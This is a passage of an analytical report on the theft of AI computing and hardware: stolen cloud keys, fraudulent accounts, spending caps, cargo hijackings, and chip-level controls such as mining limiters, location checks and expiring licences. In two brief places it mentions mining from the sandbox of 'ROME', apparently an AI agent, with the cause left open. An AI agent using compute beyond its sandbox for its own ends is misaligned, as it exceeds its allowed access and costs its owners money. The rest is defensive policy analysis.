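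Someone has to maintain the list of approved destinations, because AI developers download models and packages from many places. A training job can fail overnight because a file has moved to an unapproved address. The rule also protects only the machines behind it. A thief with full control of a cloud account can start machines on a new network without the rule, and a thief with a model key can send requests from anywhere.

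### Keys and permissions

Some keys expire after an hour or so, and the program using them requests new ones automatically. A thief who copies a one-hour key at a random moment has half an hour left on average. That would have been enough for the intruders in the AWS campaign of November 2025, who began mining within ten minutes of logging in. Machines they had started would have kept running after the key expired.

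Short-lived keys hinder resale more. In the Stony Brook experiment, the OpenAI keys went unused for weeks before someone emptied the account, so keys that expired after a day would have been worthless by then. Short-lived keys don't help if the intruder still controls the server, because the intruder can collect each new key.

Owners can also give each key only the permissions its program needs, a principle known as least privilege. There is little measured evidence for any of these controls, but the Stony Brook researchers found that thieves drained only the AI keys with unrestricted permissions. Someone must work out which permissions each program needs, though, and researchers may have to wait when they need a new type of machine.

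Microsoft recommends giving each team that uses a gateway its own key with a spending limit, instead of sharing a master key. These limits apply only to requests that pass through the gateway. The LiteLLM intruder also sought the model providers' own keys, which would let a thief bypass the gateway. The owner therefore also needs a spending limit at the provider.

### Separation of tenants

Several programs or customers often share a machine, and an intruder who enters through one may be able to reach the others. The Kestra intruder used Docker, the software that ran the machine's containers, to read other programs' settings, which often include passwords.

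Cloud providers separate customers more strongly by giving each one a virtual machine, and companies can do the same for their own teams and AI agents. But if this stops teams from sharing GPUs, one team may have to wait while another's GPUs are idle. An agent that only needs to edit and test code can work without GPUs. Blocking access to the GPUs from ROME's sandbox would have prevented the mining, whatever its cause.

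### Quotas and job accounting

Thieves with a stolen account tend to start as many machines as they can, so a quota limits the loss. In the earlier example of 64 stolen H100s, a quota of eight would have cut the loss from $26,880 to $3,360. An owner can also set the quota to zero in regions the company never uses. Quotas don't protect machines already running, and an honest startup may lose days waiting for a provider to approve more GPUs.

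The approval is also the provider's best chance to catch a fraudster. Parks and Ho both needed larger quotas and permission to pay later. The AWS terms require customers to give accurate information when they ask for more capacity, but that won't deter someone who has invented a company. Asking for payment in advance would have been more effective against Parks than against Ho, who had someone else's credit card.

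Job accounting, which assigns every GPU-hour to a person and a project, is the main control on misuse by insiders. University schedulers have long kept such records, and cloud providers have been adding them. According to FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2025-July-December Cloud Provider News*, AWS customers have been able to split costs by user, department and cost centre since December 2025. FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-08-12* (2026) describes a similar way to trace spending on AI models to the identity that made the requests.

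These records don't prevent mining, and they are useful only if someone who understands the project reads them. The head of a research group is more likely than a system administrator to notice that a student has used 5,000 GPU-hours on a project that needed 500. The records also show only which login was used, so when a thief uses a stolen login, the first suspect will be its rightful owner.

### Why a budget alert is not a cap

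Cloud customers can set a monthly budget and receive an email when spending passes it. The machines keep running, and the email may arrive long after the money is spent. AWS updates the figures used for its budget alerts up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that costs may keep rising after the alert.

Suppose a company has spent $6,000 of its $10,000 monthly budget when a thief starts 64 H100s on its account, at $448 an hour in total. The company's own machines are off for the weekend.

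| Time | Event | Cost of the theft so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The thief starts the machines | $0 |
| Saturday, 3 a.m. | Total spending passes $10,000 | $4,032 |
| Saturday, 1 p.m. | The figures update and the alert goes out | $8,512 |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | An employee reads the email and stops the machines | $28,224 |

A cap that stopped the machines at the same Saturday update would have saved $19,712, but spending would still have gone about $4,500 over budget because the cap would have relied on the same late figures.

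Thefts of model access can be even faster. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that a thief used the key of an Australian consultant, Jesse Davies, to make more than 60,000 requests overnight. In a list of victims' complaints compiled by dev.ua, another customer said that Google noticed $975 of fraud and sent an email at 11 p.m., and that the bill then grew to $18,596.

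### Spending caps

In July 2026, Google announced a spending cap that blocks further use once it is reached. According to Nambi's *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (2026), the cap takes effect within minutes for AI services because it uses estimated costs instead of waiting for billing data. It was generally available by November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

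The customer pays for anything spent before the cap takes effect, so even a delay of minutes can be expensive. A small Mexican company lost $82,314 in about 48 hours, or about $286 every ten minutes. The owner of a Brazilian tyre shop reported a card charge of $7,500 within an hour, or $1,250 every ten minutes.

The cap doesn't cover rented GPU machines. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services, two for using AI models and two for running customers' programs on demand. Machines already running continue to incur charges. The cap therefore defends against LLMjacking but does little to stop a thief who starts H100 machines to mine Pearl.

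Google lifts the cap automatically at the start of each month, so a thief whose key still works can begin again. An owner can lift it sooner, but the cap then won't trigger again that month unless the owner also raises the amount. A cap also lets anyone with a stolen key take the company's own service offline by using up the allowance.

In September AWS introduced a broader limit that pauses a whole project, including its rented machines. In late 2026 AWS was still offering it to only some customers, and recommended it mainly for experiments and learning. A customer can't set the limit below a cautious estimate of its likely spending, so a thief could use a substantial amount of computing at a company that spends $5 million a month without reaching the limit.

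The AWS limit can cause honest customers to lose their work. If they do nothing for 90 days after a project is paused, AWS permanently deletes its data. About four days before the limit is reached, an optional setting shuts down whatever costs most. This can delete the weights of a customised model for which a customer has reserved capacity, and the customer then has to train it again.

Anyone who can change a cap can also remove it. The AWS intruders of November 2025 had nearly full administrative powers, so a cap would have been much more useful if changing it had required a separate login that they didn't have.

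### Terms on mining

The largest providers have tightened their rules on mining. *Microsoft Bans Crypto Mining on Its Online Services Without Permission* (2022) reported that in December 2022 Amazon prohibited mining only during its free trial, while Google had a policy similar to Microsoft's requirement for written approval. Amazon's ban now covers every AWS service and makes customers responsible for their own users. Under the AWS free-tier terms, someone who mines on a free offer can be billed at standard rates and lose access to the account.

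Smaller GPU providers' rules on mining vary more. GPUhub forbids mining because it wants its machines used for education and research. Its policy, last changed in March 2025, names Ethereum, although Ethereum mining had ended more than two years earlier. The policy's general wording would also cover Pearl. The marketplaces Clore and Vast.ai allow mining.

A ban on mining won't deter a thief, but it lets a provider such as AWS act against any mining it finds without first working out whether the customer authorised it. A marketplace that allows mining has to rely on other signs of theft, such as a disputed card payment. A ban also stops honest customers from mining. A company like Together AI, which recovers part of the cost of its AI service in Pearl coins, could not do that on AWS.

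### Who pays after a theft

The customer usually owes the full bill at first. The AWS customer agreement makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused the problem by breaking the agreement. Providers sometimes waive such charges, but victims can't rely on this. The Mexican company had received no reduction from Google by early March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

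In 2023, Google offered to reimburse some customers for up to $1 million of unauthorised mining. Weiss (2023) reported that the offer applied only to customers enrolled in the premium tier of Google's security service. This excluded small companies without a paid security service, which are least able to absorb a large bill. Because the offer covered mining, it would not have helped a customer if a thief had used their stolen key to run language models.

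When a fraudster opens an account under a false name, the provider bears the loss. If the fraudster uses a stolen card, part of the loss may first fall on the cardholder, as happened to Marc Merrill.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

In a January 2021 executive order, President Trump directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal three years later. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2024), providers would have to run a customer identification program with minimum standards for checking who is behind each foreign account. The proposal also drew on President Biden's 2023 order on AI and covered foreigners' use of US clouds to train large models.

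The department's main concern was foreign misuse. *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers* (Friedman, 2024) quotes the department's warning that foreign attackers had used US clouds for espionage, data theft and threats to critical infrastructure. The proposal also covered foreign resellers, which could otherwise have rented out US machines without any check. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, points out that banks and some other businesses already have to identify their customers.

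The rule doesn't appear to have been finalised or to have taken effect by late 2026. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the Department of Commerce text as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump had by then revoked Biden's order, which removed part of the proposal's basis but left the requirement in his own order in place.

Identity checks would probably work best against people who open accounts in bulk. The group that created more than 130,000 trial accounts would have needed a convincing identity for each. Even at an illustrative $1 each, those identities would have cost more than $130,000, which could easily exceed the value of the computing in many of the trials. Checks could also give investigators a real name to start from.

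They would have done less against the two largest frauds described earlier. Parks lived in Nebraska, so a rule for foreign customers was not aimed at him. Ho was in Singapore but used the identity of Merrill, a Californian, so he would have avoided the foreign-customer check unless the provider had tested whether he was the person he claimed to be. A video call or a message to Merrill's company might have exposed him, but a document check might not have, because he could have sent a copy of a stolen document. An intruder who takes over a real customer's account could also avoid the identity check, because that customer has already passed it.

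Providers would have to pay for the checks, and would need to question American customers too to find out who was foreign. They would also hold more personal documents, which would be worth stealing. A large cloud provider could spread the costs over millions of customers, but a small GPU company might refuse foreign business instead.

In May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw and not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips by country. Kharon reports that the department also warned cloud providers that they may need a licence if they know a customer is training or running AI for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning gives providers a reason to investigate suspicious customers, but doesn't require them to identify every customer.

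National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* predicted that no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing once the Commerce Department formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, decided that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Pillsbury, a law firm, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. Another rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), lets companies export certain chips to China if, among other conditions, the recipient has shown "sufficient security procedures". That rule applies to buyers of chips, so it would not stop someone from renting an American GPU with a stolen payment card.

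### Which controls would have stopped which incidents

The table matches controls to the main incidents. These are judgements, since nobody has replayed the incidents with the controls in place.

| Incident | Most likely to have prevented it | Would have reduced the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at Ray and ComfyUI servers | Private network or login | Limits on outgoing connections |
| LiteLLM gateway | Private network and prompt updates | Caps at each model provider |
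| AWS accounts, November 2025 | Short-lived logins with few permissions | Low GPU quotas |
| Parks's false companies | Payment in advance | Low quotas |
| Ho's stolen identities | Contacting the people he named | Low quotas |
| Model keys resold through Jet Night | Keys with few permissions | Caps that act within minutes |
| CSIRO contractor | Limits on outgoing connections | Job accounting, if someone reviewed it |
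| ROME | No path from the sandbox to GPUs | Limits on outgoing connections |

Private networks and login requirements look like the best value, because they cost little and stop automated attacks, which reach the most victims. They would not have stopped Parks, Ho or the CSIRO contractor, who already had working accounts.

### Incentives

A provider that bills the victim in full receives the normal price for the stolen hours. This adds to its income if the machines would otherwise have been idle, but not when GPUs are sold out, as they were for much of 2026, because the thief then displaces an honest customer. Disputed bills and angry customers also cost providers money, so providers have some reason to prevent theft, but less than the victim does.

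Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often mocks Amazon, noted that a new GuardDuty feature watches for thieves running up a customer's AI bill, but customers have to pay for it after a 30-day trial. The newsletter also complained that Amazon had turned on separate, safer default settings only for newly created organisations. Changing existing customers' settings could break systems that depend on the current ones, but those customers have had the most time to accumulate old keys and forgotten machines.

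Customers pay for set-up errors even when the provider's design makes those errors easy. In 2021, the tyre shop's owner created an unrestricted Google Maps key, which was reasonably safe to publish at the time, and used it on the shop's public website. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner says that turning on Google's Gemini models for a small internal project years later gave the old key access to them too, without a warning. This is one victim's account, but the key could apparently then be used to run up charges, and the shop's bill was about $14,000 instead of the usual $44 a month.

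Software authors have a similar reason to choose open defaults, because users may switch to a rival program if they have to set up a password and a private network before they can start. Ray's maintainers can tell owners to isolate their clusters, but they don't pay for the electricity when an owner ignores the advice and someone misuses the cluster.

Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that providers should cap spending unless the customer chooses otherwise. Willison says most businesses would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, in response to the usual objection that they don't want their services to fail because of a budget. Willison's view seems right for small customers, though a hospital or a large shop might reasonably disagree.

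A default cap could account for that difference by being based on each customer's usual spending. The Mexican company normally paid $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware. A cap at ten times that amount would have stopped the theft at about $1,800, plus whatever the thief spent before the cap took effect, instead of $82,314. An honest company whose spending suddenly grew tenfold would have to confirm that it wanted to continue, and its service might be down until it did.

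## Theft of the chips themselves and controls built into them

Logins, quotas and spending caps protect computing time, but they can't stop someone from stealing the hardware before its owner switches it on. Thieves in the United States stole more valuable loads of data-centre equipment in 2026 than in earlier years, often by deceiving freight companies.

### How thieves choose and take a load

A shipper often hires a broker to find a trucking company, so the warehouse staff may never have met the driver who arrives. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) describes hijacked business email accounts as the main entry point for the quarter's most sophisticated schemes. Messages in such an account can show what a truck will carry and when, and the thieves can use the account to pose as someone the shipper trusts. They then change the delivery details or send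 their own driver to collect the load, which the trade calls a fictitious pickup. Other thieves have bought a reputable trucking company and used its record to win loads they never delivered.

Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports that fictitious pickups rose from 18% to about 25% of thefts. Their number fell, however. Verisk's CargoNet service, which collects theft reports from the US and Canada, counted 158 fictitious pickups in the second quarter, and a quarter of the 547 thefts in the third quarter is about 137. The share rose because other kinds of theft fell faster.

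Verisk notes that computer equipment worth several million dollars often travels as ordinary dry freight, with ordinary security. Some owners pay for a car to follow the truck. A consultant described two California cases in which another vehicle hit the escort car, and the truck drove on and disappeared. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) says that WIRED published the story but could not verify it, because the consultant gave too few details to identify the attacks. Two other people in freight security had heard of such attacks. One of them works for Overhaul, a company that sells freight monitoring. Overhaul had warned shippers about the suspected tactic in June, as Truck News' *Security firm warns of new tactic targeting escort-protected shipments* (2026) reported, so the accounts may not be independent.

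All three men suspected that the truck drivers were involved. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* adds that both thefts involved trucking registrations that had recently changed hands.

The $11.4 million Nvidia theft in Oakland apparently involved no force. Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*, describes a truck with a food company's logo that collected six pallets at the scheduled time on 29 August. The truck made several long stops on its way south before investigators lost track of it in San Bernardino County. The victim filed a complaint on 13 September. Police have confirmed that they are investigating a grand theft, but they have not confirmed the value of the goods or whether anyone impersonated a trucking company.

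### What the totals include

The table lists some of the largest reported losses. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports the two Reno thefts and the Mojave theft. Techstrong.it reports the Salt Lake City theft, in which someone posing as the driver took the trailer.

| Place and date | Goods | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Reno, Nevada, 2026 | Data-centre equipment | $38 million |
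| Salt Lake City, date unclear | 40 server racks and over 100,000 memory modules | About $31 million |
| Reno, July 2025 | Semiconductors and Apple products | $15 million |
| Mojave Desert area, June 2026 | Data-centre equipment | $13 million |
| Oakland, August 2026 | Nvidia hardware | $11.4 million |

Tom's Hardware cites an NBC News total of more than $100 million in computing and related equipment stolen in transit since June 2026. The article's headline says "hundreds of millions", which NBC's total does not support. Brink gives nearly $111 million for data-centre freight, which may be a more precise version of the same count.

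The other widely quoted total, more than $150 million, comes from Overhaul. Rogelberg reported in Fortune on 1 October that it covers losses of AI equipment since Overhaul began tracking them, but gave no start date. The two totals are compatible because they cover different periods, but adding them would probably count many thefts twice.

Neither total shows how much of the loss was accelerators. Overhaul's category includes other data-centre equipment, and press accounts of the wave of thefts also mention copper wire, cooling equipment and network switches. In April, for example, thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 switch modules that were being shipped from Mississippi to Texas. The stolen goods that Brink and Rogelberg identify as Nvidia products add up to between $19 million and $26 million since late 2024. The exact figure depends on whether a $7 million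 warehouse theft in December 2024 is one of the burglaries that Brink says police investigated in 2025. Other stolen shipments surely contained GPUs too, but nobody has published a breakdown.

CargoNet's totals are much larger because they cover all freight, including food and household goods. They reached $718.9 million in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as the $725 million for all of 2025, although the number of thefts fell by 25%. The figures first published for the three quarters add up to $667 million, so late reports or revisions must account for the difference.

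Computers and accessories accounted for 20 of the third quarter's 547 thefts, down from 24 a year earlier, but their share of the value stolen was probably far higher. *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (Guthrie, 2026) puts total losses for that quarter at $230.1 million, or about $77 million a month. At that rate, the $100 million NBC reported over nearly five months would be roughly a quarter of all losses, though the two counts may use different definitions.

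### Resale or mining

AI servers are valuable for their weight. An Nvidia system with eight B200 chips weighs about 142 kilograms and, at the $600,000 quoted in *DumpsterCluster*, is worth around $4,200 a kilogram. At that price, the six Oakland pallets could have held 19 such systems, with a total weight of less than three tonnes.

Besides a load's value per kilogram, thieves have to consider how hard it will be to find a buyer. In June, investigators near Chicago recovered a trailer with $300,000 of stolen copper wire, which would be worth only about $15 a kilogram if it was a full 20-tonne load. Thieves still targeted copper 34 times in the third quarter, more often than computers. Copper is easy to melt down and sell, whereas specialised data-centre equipment is probably difficult to sell, as Morales (2026) points out in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*.

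Shortages make that easier. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the black-market price of one Nvidia workstation card in China more than doubled in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that restricted Nvidia servers sell there for about twice their US retail price. The thief receives only part of the resale price because smugglers and dealers also take a share.

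A thief would make money much faster by selling the same hardware than by mining with it. At mid-November's rate of about $13 a day for a B200, an eight-GPU server priced at $600,000 would take nearly 16 years to mine that much in Pearl, before electricity costs. Selling it for a quarter of its price would bring in $150,000 immediately. Thieves also take memory modules, cables and cooling equipment, which can't mine on their own.

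Mining does give thieves a reason to steal machines built for it. Verisk found that thieves increasingly targeted cryptocurrency-mining hardware in 2025, along with computer components for businesses. In Iceland, burglars took 600 mining computers worth over $2 million from data centres in four raids around the start of 2018, according to CoinGeek. Whether the burglars meant to run the machines or sell them, their value came from the coins they could earn, whereas an AI server's value comes mainly from the demand for AI computing.

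David Warrick, an Overhaul executive, told Rogelberg that crime rings smuggle stolen AI goods to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. This is plausible given the prices, but Overhaul sells protection against these thefts. The recoveries TechSpot lists were all in the United States, though police there would be unlikely to recover goods that had already left the country.

Stolen cargo can supply only a small part of the chips smuggled into China. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled there by the end of 2025. If all of Overhaul's $150 million had been H100s worth $30,000 each, that would be 5,000 chips, less than 2% of the low estimate.

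It is also unclear whether thieves have become more interested in AI equipment or come across it more often. Overhaul's count of AI-related thefts has risen by 34% since 2024 and their total value by more than 110%, so the average loss has grown by more than half. FreightWaves argues that the increase could reflect the growth in data-centre freight. A count of shipments would help settle this by showing whether each truckload is now at higher risk. If the accounts are right, the attacks on escort cars are better evidence of deliberate targeting, because the escorts marked those loads as valuable.

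FreightWaves recommends stronger identity checks and authenticated pickups, which would address the most common deception before the truck leaves. A warehouse could call the trucking company on a number it already had and release the load only to a driver with the right code. This takes a few minutes per load, but it fails if the thieves own the trucking company. Hidden trackers can help after a theft, and one led investigators to stolen copper near Chicago, according to Morales. Thieves have responded by sending false GPS signals.

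### Nvidia's mining limiter

If built-in controls made stolen chips useless, chips would need less guarding in transit. Manufacturers have some experience restricting what chips can do after sale. Nvidia, for example, tried this to keep cryptocurrency miners from buying its gaming cards.

In February 2021, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. The card's driver, the software that lets a computer control it, watched for signs of Ethash, Ethereum's mining function. Nvidia did not publish the signs, but Ethash's heavy memory use would have been distinctive. The driver, the chip and the card's built-in start-up software also checked one another, so that installing an altered driver would not be enough to remove the limiter.

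The first version of the limiter had been out for less than three weeks when, in March, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver without it. Nvidia released a revised limiter in May and extended it to other new cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". By August, mining software could recover about 70% of full speed on those cards. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most of them, four months before Ethereum stopped using mining. Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers that October because it no longer had a purpose.

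The revised limit worked fully for about three months and partly for another nine. That could still discourage a miner who had to buy the card. If a $700 card earned $7 a day (an invented figure), it would pay for itself in 100 days at full speed and 200 days at half speed. Someone mining on a stolen card would have no purchase price to recover and would still earn $3.50 a day at half speed. A cargo thief could also sell the card to a gamer, who would not notice the limit.

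The limiter had little effect on honest owners because games don't use Ethash. But Pearl's miners perform matrix multiplication, the operation for which customers buy AI chips, so slowing all matrix multiplication would make the chips much less useful for AI. Pearl uses small whole numbers, so Nvidia could slow only whole-number multiplication, but many companies run their models in that format to save memory. Pearl's developers could also switch to another format.

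Nvidia could instead look for the steps that surround the multiplication, such as adding noise and hashing the running totals. Miners could rewrite these steps, much as they found ways around the Ethereum limiter. False alarms would also do more harm than in monitoring, because they would slow a paying customer's job rather than waste a few minutes of an administrator's time. Even a perfect limiter would slow companies that mine Pearl on their own GPUs.

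### Checking where a chip is

Location verification checks where a chip physically is without interfering with its work. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the signal cannot travel faster than light.

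Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025, as part of a service for monitoring large groups of GPUs. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings, including location information, to Nvidia's service. Nvidia said that the program could only read data and that its GPUs had no "kill switch" that would let the company turn them off.

Location checks are unlikely to deter cargo thieves. Chips in a box have no power or network connection, so a check can't find them until someone installs them, and the new user can then leave out the monitoring program. The owner would receive no signal and would learn only that the chips were missing. Trackers in the packaging are more useful during transport. Fortune (2025) reported that the US government had also used them, secretly tracking AI shipments to find out whether they ended up in China.

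The software should be more useful against someone who removes GPUs from a working data centre. If a chip that reported every day stops reporting, the owner can check the rack that day instead of discovering the loss at the next stocktake. The software might also identify a stolen chip when an honest buyer registers it with Nvidia, if Nvidia keeps a list of stolen chips and checks each registration against it.

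For this to work, Nvidia has to protect the secret key in every chip and run servers close enough to its customers for the timing measurements to be useful. The owner has to install the program and let it send data out, which may require an exception on a network that blocks outgoing connections. A flaw in the program could let intruders into thousands of servers. Customers may also object to telling their supplier where they keep their GPUs and how heavily they use them. The service is optional, so both those customers and thieves can decline it.

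### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory for some chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives the same month. As introduced, it would give the Department of Commerce 180 days to require a location check on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The department would also study stronger mechanisms it might require later.

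The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill is meant to stop smuggling and would affect theft only indirectly. The Oakland shipment was travelling from California to Texas, so an export rule would not have applied. Manufacturers might fit the check to every chip to avoid making two versions, but knowing that a stolen server was in China would not let an American owner retrieve it. The black-market price would fall only if buyers expected some consequence, such as losing software updates.

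Nvidia has lost some trust even from the discussion of such rules. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. The regulator had political reasons to make the accusation, but a foreign hospital or bank without such motives might also hesitate to buy a chip that US law requires to report its location. Supporters can reply that chips with verified locations might be easier to export, because the US government would have less reason to fear that they would end up elsewhere.

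### Licences that expire

A chip that stops working without permission would be a much stronger deterrent. In 2024, James Petrie published a design for "offline licensing", in which a regulator issues permission that runs out. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The regulator signs a digital licence that names one chip and allows it a certain amount of use, for example 720 hours.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature. The chip doesn't need an internet connection.
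3. The chip counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, it stops or slows until the owner loads a new licence.

If manufacturers shipped chips without a licence and buyers loaded the first licence after delivery, a cargo thief would have GPUs that nobody could use. The thief could still sell a stolen server's ordinary processors, memory and drives, which can be worth a lot during a shortage. Licensing would not stop intruders or dishonest employees, because they use chips that the owner has already licensed.

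Phones provide some evidence that this can work. After Apple introduced a lock in 2013 that stops a thief from reactivating an iPhone, officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by about 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco within a year. But a decade later, thieves in London were still taking tens of thousands of phones a year, and many reached China, where dealers could sell the parts. The effect on AI chip theft would depend on whether buyers of stolen chips could unlock them.

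Petrie argued that a version could be installed on existing chips by updating their built-in software, and that the H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. He acknowledged that someone with physical access and the right equipment might defeat it. A dealer with a few hundred stolen chips would have the time and a financial reason to try, although the work might be too expensive to repeat on each chip.

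The licensing system would need protection too. Anyone who stole the signing key could unlock stolen chips, and if the system allowed the regulator to cancel licences early, an attacker who broke into it might be able to disable working chips. In 2022, hackers stole files from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the mining limiter, and other criminals later used leaked Nvidia certificates to make malicious programs look genuine.

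Honest owners would lose computing time when licensing failed. If a company renewed licences on 10,000 GPUs every month and 99.9% of the renewals succeeded, ten GPUs would still stop each month, and a training job that needed one of them might stop too. If a fault at the regulator halted all 10,000 for six hours, the lost time would be worth $164,400 at October's price for completed H100 rentals. A longer licence or a grace period would reduce this risk, but would also give a thief more time to use chips stolen after activation.

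Regular renewal would also give the issuing government power over every owner. It could refuse new licences during a trade dispute, and a foreign customer could not quickly replace its chips. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly rejected kill switches, arguing that they would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. Both objections would hold even if Nvidia had no foreign sales to protect.

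Protection against cargo theft doesn't require renewal. A manufacturer could ship each chip locked, send the buyer a code after confirming delivery, and have no further control over it. The thieves in Oakland would have had six pallets of hardware they couldn't unlock, and owners would not risk losing the use of working chips through a missed renewal or a political shutdown. The manufacturer would need to protect its codes, issue them promptly even at weekends, and have a way to handle chips resold before activation. This arrangement would do less against smuggling, because a smuggler who buys chips through a front company would receive the code like any other customer.
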